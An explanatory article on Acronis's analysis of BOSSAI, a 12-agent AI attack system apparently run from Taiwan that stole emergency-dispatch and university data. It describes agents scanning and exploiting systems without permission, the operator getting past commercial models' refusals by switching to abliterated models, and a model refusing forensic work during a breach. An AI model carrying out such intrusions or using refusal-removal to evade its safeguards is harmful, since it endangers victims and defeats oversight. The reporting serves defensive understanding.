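# BOSSAI: how Acronis found and analysed an AI agent attack system run from Taiwan

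## Acronis, Taiwan's 119 service and the terms needed

BOSSAI is a system of 12 AI agents for attacking computer networks. The security company Acronis made it public on 4 November 2026 in *BOSSAI*, an analysis of files from the attacker's own server. Acronis attributed the system to one person in Taiwan, who had aimed it at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the researchers were highly confident of this attribution and placed the person in Hualien City, on the island's east coast. The same outlet counted about ten organisations, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, where the agents were known to have broken into systems or collected data.

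### The company and its researchers

Acronis sells protection against the kind of attack it described. Its products include backup and recovery, email security, and software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an intruder (Tarre, 2026, *Acronis says frontier AI is speeding cyber attacks*). It also runs a service in which specialists do this monitoring for customers. *Acronis stories*, SecurityBrief's news page about the company, reports that the service is growing by more than 50% a quarter.

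Acronis's Threat Research Unit studies attackers. Its staff track how criminals and spies adopt AI, analyse the resulting techniques, and publish their findings. The BOSSAI analysis lists the unit as an author, along with three of its staff, Eliad Kimhy, Santiago Pontiroli and Subhajeet Singha.

Acronis earns more when organisations worry about attacks, and the story of a lone attacker reaching hundreds of victims with AI is good advertising for it. Its broader claims about where crime is heading therefore deserve some caution. The details of the case are harder to dismiss, because many are unflattering to the AI. Acronis reported that the agents made mistakes, overwhelmed the attacker with output and passed over promising targets. The company had also not been presenting AI as wholly new. In July 2026 Pontiroli called it "an accelerator rather than a fundamentally new category of cyber threat",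 in a statement that Tarre quoted. That view is moderate for a security vendor, but it also suits Acronis, which benefits if the familiar defences it already sells still work.

### Agents, tools and models

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model with tools and a task, which it works on over many steps. At each step, software around the model carries out the commands it writes and returns the results, and the model uses them to produce its next command. For example, an agent given the task of finding out why a website is slow might read the server's logs, change a setting, load the page again and, if it is still slow, try something else. Agents also have ordinary, legal uses, and most of the work inside BOSSAI would look familiar to anyone who uses them in an office. Some of its 12 agents did little but build and maintain servers.

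An agent can use only the tools connected to it. An MCP server is a program that connects them through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. It gives the model a list of the actions a tool offers, runs the one the model picks, and returns the output as text. With an MCP server for a calendar, a model can look for a free afternoon and book a meeting. The BOSSAI operator is the person who, according to Acronis, built the system and directed its agents. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* that the operator used MCP servers to connect models to network scanners, password-guessing programs and software that controls a web browser. These were existing tools that security staff also use.

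Their legitimate use is penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. After hackers entered its systems, the fire department of Taoyuan, a city in northern Taiwan, said that it would now run such tests regularly (張, 2026, *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制*). The same attack without permission is a crime, so a professional tester normally has the permission in writing, in an engagement letter.

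Several groups of programmers have published open-source platforms that hand this work to AI agents. Anyone can download one and give it a target, and its agents will scan the target, test suspected weaknesses and write up the results. The software works equally well without an engagement letter. The BOSSAI operator relied on such platforms, and Acronis named their future use as one of the questions its investigation raised.

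An AI agent also needs a model to decide what it does. A commercial model comes from a company that trained it to decline harmful requests. It will help a customer set up a server, but it should refuse to break into somebody else's. An abliterated model is one whose trained tendency to refuse has been removed. This requires access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, because whoever does it has to find the internal pattern associated with refusing and edit it out. Customers of a company that keeps its weights private cannot do this. Abliterated models therefore start out as freely downloadable ones, and the BOSSAI operator ran them on hardware under the operator's own control. If such a model is given a bank's address and told to find a way in, it will try. Acronis found that the operator's abliterated models were less effective than the commercial ones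 and short of computing power.

Several of the confirmed thefts used SQL injection, which means making a website pass an attacker's commands to its database. SQL is the language most websites use to request data from their databases. Suppose a university's site has a box for a student number. A carelessly written site puts whatever the visitor types directly into the database request. A student who types a number gets one record back, but an attacker who types a fragment of SQL can change the request itself, and the database may then return every record it holds. Programmers have known for decades that they can prevent this by passing a visitor's text to the database strictly as data, never as part of a command. BOSSAI's agents still took data this way from a Taiwanese lending firm and three Thai universities, The Hacker News reported.

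Acronis ended its analysis with a list of indicators of compromise, which are traces that others can use to recognise the same attacker, such as the internet addresses of the attacker's servers or the fingerprints of malicious files. If a hospital finds a listed address in its old logs, it has good reason to investigate and can block the address in the meantime. These lists quickly become outdated because an attacker who rents a new server gets a new address.

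### What 119 is and what a dispatch record contains

People in Taiwan dial 119 for a fire engine or an ambulance and 110 for the police. City and county fire departments answer the 119 calls. *調查報告* (Investigation Report), from the Control Yuan (監察院), the branch of Taiwan's government that examines the conduct of officials, describes the process. Where a department runs the National Fire Agency's dispatch software, the call-taker uses one program to open a case, send a crew and follow the case afterwards. The crew receives the caller's identity and telephone number, the address, a short summary of the incident and map coordinates.

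Ambulance crews keep a separate patient care record. In New Taipei, the city that surrounds the capital, they fill it in on a tablet, which also sends the patient's vital signs and heart trace to the hospital before the ambulance arrives. A leak from this system would expose medical details, while a leak from the dispatch system would mostly expose the locations and times of incidents.

BOSSAI's agents copied dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei. The Hacker News listed the contents as incident times, response types, case status and street-level locations, and stressed that these were case records, not live tracking of ambulances. To give an invented example, a record might show that a crew went out at 3:10 a.m. to a cardiac arrest on a particular street and that the case is now closed. The outlet's list does not include names or telephone numbers.

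A line like that is worth money to a funeral company, because the first company to reach a bereaved family tends to get the funeral. According to Taiwan's Control Yuan (監察院), prosecutors charged ten members of New Taipei's fire department with taking about NT$1.54 million in bribes from funeral companies for tips about deaths and emergencies. The companies mostly paid for each funeral they won, at NT$3,000 to NT$15,000 each.

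*調查局偵破殯葬業者夥同駭客長期竊取消防局救護即時資訊案* (2025), a press release from the Investigation Bureau of Taiwan's Ministry of Justice (法務部調查局), describes one case in which several funeral companies paid a hacker for a feed of emergency calls. The feed showed the time, the crew sent, the type of case, the address and the coordinates. Employees watched it in shifts around the clock. When it showed a serious injury or a cardiac arrest, a salesperson went to the scene, and some were handing out business cards before the ambulance arrived. According to the Bureau, this brought in five to ten extra funerals a month.

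That scheme ran for more than four years and grew to cover live cases from 21 of Taiwan's cities and counties. The Bureau attributed it to programs the hacker had written and did not mention AI. The theft of 119 data is therefore not proof of what AI agents have made possible, because one person with ordinary software had already done it on a larger scale.

The dispatch systems were also less well protected than their importance suggests. The National Fire Agency had given its own dispatch software the lowest of three protection ratings, arguing in part that the agency does not itself answer calls from the public. The Control Yuan (監察院) rejected this because a leak could reveal how crews were moving during a disaster or a war. All local fire departments outside Taipei and New Taipei, including Taoyuan's, were in a security class that did not require software to detect intruders on individual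 machines. 張 reported that Taoyuan's department said after the break-in that it would deploy such software.

### Timeline

Acronis came to BOSSAI through a server, and the Taiwanese police came to their case through a dishonest undertaker.

- April 2026: Hackers begin using AI agents against the systems of national and local fire agencies. This date comes from the Taiwanese investigators. 詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, gives the same month for the start of the undertaker's alleged arrangement with them.

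- 2 September 2026: Police in Zhongli, a district of Taoyuan, arrest a man on suspicion of fraud. He had allegedly told bereaved families that a public authority had assigned him to arrange the funeral, charged them heavily and then failed to deliver. A loud quarrel with one family had brought officers to the scene, according to 詹. Police and the Investigation Bureau then set out to learn how he had known about the deaths, and compared unusual connections to the fire departments' systems with other digital traces.

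- 4 November 2026: Acronis publishes its analysis. By this time the Taiwanese inquiry is two months old, so the publication cannot have set it off.

- 10 to 13 November 2026: Investigators search homes and seize computers and phones. The dates differ between agencies. The police account, in 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), has searches and arrests on 10 and 12 November, and includes a dealer in second-hand radios whom the police accuse of selling sets tuned to fire-service channels. The Investigation Bureau gave 12 and 13 November, with searches at eight addresses in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan. The two agencies may simply have been counting different raids.

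- 16 November 2026: The authorities make the case public. The Investigation Bureau says that three suspected hackers ran an automated attack system named BOSSAI from rented servers abroad and sold what they took to undertakers. It names the National Fire Agency and Taoyuan's fire department as victims, whereas the dispatch records in Acronis's analysis came from Taipei. Courts had ordered some of the suspects into detention, but this was a precaution and no court had convicted anyone, as Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) noted the next day.

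## The attacker's server and the evidence taken from it

The operator ran the attacks from the server whose files Acronis analysed. At first it looked like a misconfigured development system, a computer where a programmer tests unfinished software without properly restricting access. The mistake was understandable, because a platform for AI agents consists mostly of code, settings and logs, whatever the agents are for. The server held more than 90,000 files, which The Hacker News listed as the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools, credentials and victims' data.

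The number of files doesn't measure how much the operator stole. The Hacker News did not break the total down by type, and a single open-source program can add thousands of files to a disk.

### How Acronis found the server

Acronis did not explain in its summary or introduction how it found the server, and the press reports do not cover this either. Acronis wrote only that it had identified and investigated the campaign "in recent weeks", which suggests September or October 2026.

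The best clue is the word "misconfigured", which suggests that the server was showing files to anyone who connected. Several other attackers made that mistake in 2026. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, from the security company Hunt.io, drew on three open directories, which are folders that a web server lists to any visitor. Hunt.io's collection system had archived the directories, which held 585 files totalling 470 megabytes, between 9 and 13 July. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the research group Unit 42 discovered a different attacker because a misconfigured agent program had exposed the attacker's material. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed AI assisted mass exploitation and credential harvesting* (2026) describes an exposed server with more than 13,000 files, whose owner used AI agents in daily work.

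Acronis may well have found BOSSAI in the same way. It could also have started from an attack on a customer, or from a tip, and followed the traces back. How it found the server affects how complete the evidence is. An open folder contains only what the attacker put there, while a copy of the whole disk might also include system logs and deleted files. Hunt.io published the dates, the number of files and their total size. For BOSSAI, the press reports give only the approximate number of files and a period of 12 days.

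### The 12 days of observation

Reyes (2026), in *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*, and Radar Digital both wrote that the researchers watched the operation for 12 days. Neither described what the researchers did on those days. The researchers may have returned to a running server and seen new files appear, or copied the files once and found 12 days of activity recorded in them.

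Reyes's wording suggests that the server was still running. The same article reports that in at least eight countries, the agents had scanned or queued targets but had not yet attacked them when the researchers looked. This also suggests a running server, but a single copy made while the operator was active could contain the same queue, so the question remains open.

Either way, 12 days is a short period. Taiwanese investigators date the attacks on the fire agencies from April 2026, about half a year before Acronis published. The roughly ten organisations where Acronis found a break-in or data collection are therefore best read as a minimum. Three of the 12 agents were idle in the period Acronis examined but may have been active earlier. Still, it would be wrong to scale the figures up, because stolen data and old logs accumulate on a server, and some of what Acronis counted may long predate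 the 12 days.

### What each kind of file can prove

The agents' conversations are probably the most valuable part of the collection. An attacker who uses agents has to write out orders in full sentences, which an attacker working without AI has little reason to do. The software that runs an agent normally saves these orders to disk, along with the model's replies, the commands the model issued and the results.

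These logs are strong evidence of what happened in the conversation. Acronis reported that commercial models responded to the operator with requests for proof that an action was legal, and that the operator had told the agents not to bother their owner with questions. If the logs are genuine, they establish both points because they contain the text of the requests and the instruction.

The agents' logs are much weaker evidence of what happened on somebody else's computer. When an agent writes that it has found a serious flaw in a website, the log proves only that the agent wrote this. Lagonsin reported that BOSSAI's agents sometimes mistook failed tests for successes, and The Hacker News described a scanning tool that wrongly reported a critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre. An analyst therefore has to check the agent's summary against the target's raw reply, which the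 log normally also contains. If the reply lists the tables in a database, the attack worked, but if it is an error page, the attack probably failed.

Acronis evidently did some checking of this kind, since it caught false reports and separated confirmed results from unconfirmed ones. At two Thai universities, for example, it confirmed that SQL injection was possible but did not confirm any theft. The press reports do not include Acronis's standard for calling a result confirmed.

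Logs can also start after the break-in. The files from the Thai ministry case recorded an agent exploring the ministry's machines, but Hunt.io could not readily tell from the documents it reviewed how the attacker had got in.

A command history is a computer's list of the commands a user has typed into its text-only control window. It shows which programs the user ran, against which addresses and in what order. It usually leaves out the results, and on many systems the times, and the user can edit or delete it. Commands that an AI agent runs often appear only in the agent's own logs, so in a case like this the history gives some idea of how much the operator did by hand.

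Hacking tools show what an attacker could have done, but security staff have the same programs, so the target lists stored alongside them are better evidence of intent. In Thailand, the operator selected 489 potential targets across 45 institutions, and Acronis confirmed data theft at three universities. Besides the ten or so organisations with confirmed access or data collection, Reyes counted about 15 that the agents attacked without a confirmed break-in. That makes around 25 in all, so most of the "hundreds of organisations" in Acronis's summary must be places that the agents had only scanned or that the operator had only put on a list.

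Credentials are harder to interpret, because they may be the operator's own logins or stolen ones. A victim's password on the server might have come from a break-in, an old leak or a guess that never worked. Researchers need other evidence that it was used, since testing it by logging in without permission is generally a crime. At a company that supplies fire-dispatch technology, the agents got into the database's control panel with a default password that anyone can look up. Finding such a password in the operator's files would prove very little. The evidence of harm is that the agents reached at least 18 of the company's database tables.

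Victims' data is the best evidence of theft if it could only have come from inside the victim's system. Dispatch records from seven districts of Taipei and a university's table of administrators meet that test. The Mexican data does not, because much or all of it may already have been public. According to Reyes, the operator compiled about 206,800 Mexican home telephone records from government statistics, postal code lists and data from the telecoms authority. Lagonsin reported about 124,000 more from a directory website. Finding the details of some 330,000 people on the attacker's server therefore does not prove a huge break-in. Even data that was clearly stolen does not show whether anyone bought it or who the buyer was.

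A Taipei fire department platform left patient data from 2018, including heart traces and ambulance video, open to anyone without a login. The researchers did not report finding copies of those files on the operator's server. Such copies would have proved theft. The Hacker News noticed that Acronis mentions stolen medical data in its summary but, in its detailed account of this platform, says only that the records were exposed. Until Acronis explains the difference, the detailed account is safer to rely on.

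All of this depends on the files being genuine. Attackers sometimes plant material to put the blame on someone else, and Tenable took that possibility seriously in another case from 2026, in which only the security company Dream Security had published an analysis of an attacker's archive. Faking tens of thousands of files that agree with one another would be a lot of work, and nothing in the coverage of BOSSAI suggests that anyone did. But as in the Dream Security case, no second company has published its own analysis of the files.

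### What Acronis published and who can check it

Acronis published an account of the campaign, a diagram of the 12 agents, sections on the operator's infrastructure, victims and tools, and the indicators of compromise. It also gave many exact figures. Press reports based on its analysis identify the private victims only by type, such as "a Taiwanese lending firm", and do not name the operator.

Acronis does not appear to have released the files themselves. It had good reasons not to, since they contain personal data and possibly passwords that still work, and another attacker might use the agents' conversations as a manual. But readers see only the excerpts and totals that Acronis selected, and cannot search the rest for evidence against its conclusions.

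Some of its claims are open to checking by people who hold other records.

| Claim | Who could check it | What they would use |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's servers contacted a given organisation | That organisation | Its own logs and the addresses Acronis published |
| Agents copied a table of 2,563 administrators from a Thai university | The university | Its database and access logs |
| A mobile payment service accepted cards with the wrong security code | The service | A test of its own system |
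| Commercial models refused to attack | The companies that run the models | Their records of the operator's accounts, if they kept them |
| Abliterated models did nearly all the attacking | Taiwanese investigators | The seized computers, if these include the operator's |
| More than half of one tool's most serious findings were false | Anyone with the full set of files | The tool's reports and the targets' replies |

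A match with a published address shows at most that a machine the operator used contacted the organisation, perhaps only to scan it. The address may have belonged to another customer of the same hosting company a month earlier. The organisation would still have to compare dates and look for signs that data left its network.

The criminal case may provide the most important outside check. 報新聞 reported that the police seized desktop computers, laptops, tablets, phones and notebooks. The police had followed a different trail to their suspects than Acronis had. The Investigation Bureau's use of the name BOSSAI would be strong confirmation if the Bureau had found it on a suspect's computer. But the Bureau could have taken the name from Acronis's analysis, which had been public for 12 days when the Bureau made its statement on 16 November.

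### Whether anyone warned the victims

On 9 November The Hacker News wrote that Acronis's report did not say whether anyone had told the affected organisations or Taiwan's authorities, or whether outsiders could still reach the exposed data. Reyes, relying on The Hacker News, listed both points as unknown the same day. Lagonsin's article of 18 November mentions neither, and no later statement from Acronis has been found.

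Taoyuan's fire department said on 16 November, as 張 reported, that it had "received intelligence" and had then changed the security of the links between its system and others. It did not name the source or give a date. The intelligence may have come from Acronis, but the police and the Investigation Bureau are likelier sources, because they had been studying connections to the department's systems as part of their inquiry and would have had good reason to share what they found. 詹 also reported the statement and added that the department would regularly change the encryption settings that protect its communications. That measure addresses the alleged radio eavesdropping, which was part of the police case but not of Acronis's. Neither 張 nor 詹 quoted Taipei's fire department.

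Acronis may have warned people privately. Security companies often do so without announcing it, and the police may ask them to keep quiet. Acronis published its analysis six days before the first raids, which weakly suggests that it was not working closely with the Taiwanese investigators. Publishing a list of the operator's own server addresses gives a suspect a reason to wipe disks, so investigators who knew the analysis was coming would probably have asked for a delay.

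The omission matters most for the patient records in Taipei. Anyone who found the platform that held them could open it without a password, so describing it publicly was a risk until somebody closed it. If the researchers did spend 12 days watching a live operation, they may also have seen the names of organisations that the agents had queued but not yet attacked, and those organisations had the most to gain from a warning.

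## What Acronis meant by a mesh of 12 agents

Acronis worked out from files on the operator's server that the system consisted of 12 AI agents, which it called a mesh. The agents did not communicate with one another, even though "mesh" suggests that they passed work between themselves. The operator moved results between them by copying and pasting text.

### What the agents did

Nine of the 12 agents were active in the period Acronis examined. Lagonsin listed their tasks as managing infrastructure, scanning, writing reports and exploitation. Managing infrastructure means setting up servers, installing software on them and fixing what breaks. A scanning agent looks for an organisation's machines on the internet, identifies the software they run and tests it for weaknesses. Exploitation means using a weakness to enter a system or copy data out of it. Report writing condenses the pages of raw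 output that scanning tools produce. The operator also had AI models write code. The operator used commercial models for much of the coding and for managing the servers, while the attacking agents ran almost entirely on abliterated models.

Three of BOSSAI's 12 agents were idle, and some of the others only built and maintained servers. Neither Lagonsin nor Reyes reported how many of the nine active agents carried out attacks, and it may have been only a few. *One Hacker Used 12 AI Agents to Target Taiwan's Emergency Services* (Cerrudo, 2026), published the same day as Acronis's findings, called BOSSAI a "12-agent attack system", which makes it sound as if all 12 were attacking.

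The number 12 is also somewhat arbitrary, because a single model can serve as several agents if its owner starts it several times with different instructions. An operator could use one agent to scan both websites and mail servers, or a separate agent for each. Acronis noted that the roles in BOSSAI overlapped at times, which may mean that the operator added agents as needed instead of planning 12 positions. Overlap is useful when one agent fails at a job and another can try it, but it makes comparing systems by their number of agents nearly meaningless. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a system with almost four times as many agents as BOSSAI, but this doesn't mean that it was four times as dangerous.

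### Platforms, tools and hardware

A harness is the software that runs a model's commands and returns the results. Acronis found that BOSSAI used various harnesses, so the agents were probably not 12 copies of one program. Part of the system came from the open-source penetration-testing platforms, which typically include instructions for the model, connections to scanning tools and a format for reports. Users of these platforms therefore don't have to turn a general language model into a tester or an attacker themselves.

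MCP servers connected the models to further tools. Lagonsin named five programs, along with software for controlling a web browser.

| Tool | What security staff use it for |
|---|---|
| Nmap | Finding out which machines on a network respond and what services they run |
| sqlmap | Testing whether a website is open to SQL injection |
| Metasploit | Trying out known attacks on known weaknesses |
| Hydra | Checking whether passwords are easy to guess |
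| Ghidra | Working out what a program does without its source code |
| Browser automation | Loading pages, filling in forms and clicking buttons as a visitor would |

These tools do most of the technical work in an AI-run attack. The model chooses a tool, points it at a target and interprets the output. This helps a weak model because it doesn't have to invent an attack, but it can still misread the result.

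Connecting the tools to a model also took little invention. *PentestMCP* (2025), a research toolkit for penetration testing, provides MCP servers for Nmap, Metasploit and other programs. Its Metasploit server gives a model separate actions for finding a suitable attack, reading how it works, running it and using the resulting connection. The researchers built the first version to demonstrate that an agent could break into a vulnerable system from start to finish. Anyone assembling similar tools in 2026 had published examples to follow, though there is no sign that the BOSSAI operator used *PentestMCP*.

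All this software ran on both owned and rented hardware. Lagonsin described a fleet of virtual private servers, graphics processors on the operator's premises, and further rented computing power. A virtual private server is a share of a hosting company's computer, which the customer controls as if it were a separate machine. Attackers like them because the victim's logs record the rented server's address instead of the attacker's. 張 reported that the Investigation Bureau's suspects allegedly used their rented servers this way.

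The graphics processors ran the abliterated models. A language model needs a lot of fast memory, and agents running on the same processors have to share it or wait their turn. Because computing power was short, the nine active agents may not all have worked at full speed at the same time. Agents that used commercial models didn't put this load on the operator's machines, because those models normally run on the provider's computers.

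### How a finding passed from one agent to the next

The attacks on Thai universities show roughly how a job moved through the system. Lagonsin reported that the operator started with infrastructure search tools, which find machines connected to the internet. The searches produced hundreds of possible targets, and the operator prioritized those that seemed most likely to be vulnerable. From there, a job would have gone roughly as follows.

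A scanning agent receives a few of the websites and works through them. It runs a tool, reads the output and picks another tool until it has something to report, such as a search box that seems to pass a visitor's text straight to the database. It then writes a report, which no other agent receives, and stops.

The operator then opens the report and decides whether to pursue the finding. If so, the operator pastes the text into an attacking agent's conversation and adds an instruction to test the search box. The attacking agent has no record of the scan beyond the pasted text. If the scanning agent mistook an error page for a success, the attacking agent starts with the same mistake and has to discover it through its own tests. If the weakness is real, the attacking agent may copy data out and write another report. The operator can paste that report into another agent to summarise it or take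 the attack further.

The Hacker News and Lagonsin both described this manual copying, so it is one of the better-documented details of how BOSSAI worked, although both relied on Acronis. Lagonsin wrote that the operator "often" pasted one agent's report into another, so the operator may sometimes have used another method, such as telling an agent to open a saved file. In each case, a person had to start the next step.

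The copying was tedious, but it gave the operator a chance to catch errors. The agents had instructions not to bother the operator during a job, so the handover was the natural time to check findings and discard false ones. The operator may not always have done this, since someone with dozens of reports waiting may well paste them without reading them closely.

### Whether BOSSAI was a mesh

In computer networking, a mesh is an arrangement in which machines connect directly to one another, so data can take many routes and no single machine is essential. Software companies use "agent mesh" in a similar sense. *Hands-on with Agent Mesh* (Rangarajan, 2026) offered a workshop on building systems whose agents "communicate, coordinate, and complete tasks" through events, which are automatic notices that something has happened. In a full mesh, 12 agents would have 66 direct connections, one for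 every pair. BOSSAI's agents had no direct connections to one another, and a network engineer would call their arrangement a star, with the operator at the centre.

The word "mesh" has already misled people. In *AI代理人資安威脅加劇*, 商傳媒 (Sun Media, 2026) told Taiwanese readers that BOSSAI had a distributed architecture and presented it as an example of agents able to fight in coordination. Acronis's caption, which describes the 12 agents as "working together in different roles", encourages that reading. Acronis did not hide the manual copying, since the press learned of it from the company's findings, but it chose a name that suggests the agents coordinated automatically.

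Programs can cooperate without sending each other anything, so the lack of direct communication does not settle the matter. JigJoy's *The Best Multi-Agent Architecture of 2026 Was Designed in 1975* describes Hearsay-II, a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University. Its separate programs for sounds, words and grammar all monitored a shared store of results called a blackboard. When the program for sounds added a result, the program for words could use it, and in this way the system turned a recording into a sentence with no program in charge.

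BOSSAI's agents could in principle have worked this way, because Acronis found the whole operation in a single environment, with the agents' output on the same server. But if the agents had been watching a shared folder for new findings, the operator would have had little reason to paste reports from one to another. The pasting is fairly good evidence that BOSSAI had no working blackboard, or at least not one the operator could rely on.

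A more useful test is whether one agent's results change what another agent does, and who makes that happen. If a person uses one agent to look after a server and another to draft letters, neither affects the other's work, so they are separate assistants with the same owner. At the opposite extreme, agents divide up a task, exchange results and change the plan without waiting for a person. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 that seems to have come close to this.

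BOSSAI was between a mesh and a set of separate assistants. Its agents built on one another's results, but only when the operator relayed them. The agents that maintained servers were closer to separate assistants, since they prepared machines for the others and had few findings to pass on. BOSSAI can fairly be called a system because its parts had one owner, shared tools and servers, and contributed to the same attacks, but "mesh" overstates how connected they were.

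The operator's role in BOSSAI also differed from what people usually mean by keeping a human in charge of AI agents. *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge* (Gölles, 2026) describes a lawful set-up of about the same size. Nine agents prepare meetings, draft quotes and write content, each with its own folder, rules and inbox, and nothing goes out to a customer except through Gölles. BOSSAI's agents could scan and attack other people's computers without asking the operator, but they needed the operator to pass reports between them. This slowed the work down and did very little to protect anyone outside.

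### What the operator's position meant for speed and scale

In a relay of this kind, an agent works through each job as fast as its model and tools allow, but the system waits for a person between jobs. The agent's part can be very fast. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, an article from a university security centre in Texas, quotes the research group Unit 42 on an agent in another case that did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes".

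Some invented figures show how quickly this becomes the limit. Suppose the operator needs three minutes to read a report, decide what to do with it and paste it into the next agent, and so can handle 20 reports an hour. If nine agents each finish a job every 20 minutes, they produce 27 reports an hour, and the backlog grows by seven an hour. A tenth agent would add three more reports an hour to the backlog without increasing the number of findings the operator follows up. Overnight, the agents could keep working through a list of targets, but the operator would not pass on any findings until morning.

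Acronis reported much the same problem, with agents producing more than the operator could handle. This may also help explain why BOSSAI targeted far more organisations than it broke into. An agent can scan a long list of organisations without a handover, but a break-in may need several. The relay can't fully explain the gap, because many targets would have had no weakness that these tools could find.

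Acronis wrote in its introduction that BOSSAI attacked as fast as the groups described in threat reports by the AI company Anthropic. That is plausible for a single scan or attack, but less plausible for the whole campaign with one person pasting text between agents. If the Investigation Bureau is right that three people were involved, they could have shared the work and cleared more of the backlog, but they would still have passed text between agents at human speed.

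BOSSAI was also fragile because it depended on one person. A true mesh keeps working when it loses a member. If the police had arrested the operator, agents in the middle of a job might have finished it, but nobody would have passed their findings along.

Linking agents so that one's report automatically starts another's job is an ordinary programming task, and Rangarajan's workshop taught it to developers as a practical exercise. The operator may have lacked the time or skill to link the agents, or found the various harnesses hard to connect. Distrust of the agents would also have been a good reason not to link them, since an automatic link would have sent the attacking agents after every false finding.

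## Which AI models refused and which did the attacking

BOSSAI's attacking agents ran on weaker models than the agents that maintained its servers, and the operator does not seem to have wanted this. Commercial models built much of the system but objected when the operator asked them to attack. Acronis concluded that these refusals forced the operator to turn to abliterated models. The case is useful evidence on whether refusals do any good, but the evidence is more mixed than this summary suggests.

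### What the commercial models did and what they declined

Acronis described the commercial models, which built servers and wrote code for the operator, as willing to "aid and abet" in various ways. Much of this work gives no sign of its purpose, since a request to install a database on a rented server looks the same whether the customer plans to store recipes or stolen dispatch records. The purpose may have been obvious in some conversations. Acronis's phrase suggests this, because aiding and abetting normally means knowingly helping with a crime, but readers would need to see the conversations to judge.

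The models that objected began to do so when prompted to look for weaknesses in a target or exploit them. That is fairly early, because a model that objected only to the break-in itself would already have given the operator a list of ways in.

Several models asked the operator to prove that the requested action was legal, and refused when no proof came. Asking for proof, such as a tester's engagement letter, makes more sense than refusing outright, because many people who make such requests do so legitimately. Nick Biasini, a researcher at Cisco's security research group Talos, made this point in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). He called it "a tough spot" for the models, which have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

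Refusals can also hurt defenders. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* gives the example of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. During a breach in July 2026, the company's main cloud-based model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response.

Chinese models also refused to help the BOSSAI operator hack, and their replies included lectures on cyber law. Acronis called them commercial open-source models, which suggests that anyone can download them. An attacker can therefore get around their refusals by finding an abliterated copy, one edited so that it rarely refuses. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found edited versions of several recent Chinese models on the platform. Neither Lagonsin nor Reyes named the models in BOSSAI, so the operator may have used edited versions of the same models that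 had refused in the attacks.

### How complete the refusals were

Acronis wrote that every prompt aimed at finding or exploiting weaknesses "was met with resistance". The Hacker News wrote that commercial models "mostly refused" to help with attacks, and Reyes, who relied on The Hacker News, repeated the phrase. Lagonsin was even more cautious, reporting refusals "in several cases".

All of these can be true. Resistance is broader than refusal, since a model that objects once and then complies has still resisted. If every such prompt met some objection and most ended in refusal, Acronis and The Hacker News are both right, and commercial models did a small part of the attacking. The Hacker News wrote that the attacking agents ran "almost entirely" on abliterated models, which allows for exceptions. But the outlet may have softened a claim it could not check.

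None of these wordings includes the number of prompts. "Every prompt" could mean three or 300, but only 300 refusals would be good evidence that a model refuses reliably, because its answers can vary between attempts. Acronis could probably get the number from the operator's logs and publish it without revealing anything about the victims.

### The switch to abliterated models

Abliterated models solved the operator's problem with refusals, but they were less effective than the commercial models. Lagonsin reported that they sometimes produced false findings or missed targets, which made extra work for the operator.

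Model size, rather than the editing, may have been the main cause. The largest models need far more memory than a few graphics processors have, so people who run models on their own hardware often use smaller ones, which tend to make more mistakes whether or not they refuse. If that happened here, an attacker with more money for hardware could have run a larger model and lost less by switching.

Cisco Talos' earlier study, *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, found that a lack of resources limited the use of uncensored models, and that many criminals chose to trick mainstream models instead. The BOSSAI operator, however, used uncensored models.

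Finding an abliterated model is easy. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker. In early October it removed one whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Other models by the same maker stayed up, and the company did not respond when asked why it had removed only that one. Its rules ban models designed for breaking into systems, but a model with its refusals removed was not necessarily designed for that. Attackers have fewer than 6,500 useful choices, since many of these models are probably near-copies of one another or too weak to run an attack.

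Removing a model's refusals also takes little effort. The law firm Akerman summarised a test in which a *Financial Times* journalist did this to one of Meta's models in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The creator of the tool the journalist used reports that people have made more than 3,500 modified models with it, which have had 13 million downloads in total.

Some sellers offer models that do not refuse requests. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found an uncensored AI service sold by subscription on a hacking forum. Gizmodo's *While AI industry frets over safeguards one company is building a model* describes a start-up in Palo Alto, California, that openly promotes AI that "doesn't say no". The start-up's latest model is based on GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Subscribers normally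 don't have to run the model themselves, so the shortage of computing power that held BOSSAI back may be less of a problem for the next attacker.

### Whether the refusals limited the harm

The argument that refusals limited the harm has four premises:

1. The operator asked commercial models to attack.
2. The models refused consistently.
3. The models that the operator used instead were worse at attacking.
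4. This difference reduced the harm to victims.

If all four hold, the companies that trained their models to refuse deserve some credit for BOSSAI reaching so few of its hundreds of targets, as far as is known.

The operator almost certainly asked AI models to help with attacks, because Acronis had the agents' conversations and some models refused. But refusals can only stop requests that look like attacks, and much of the work behind an attack doesn't look like one, so the models helped when the operator asked for servers and code.

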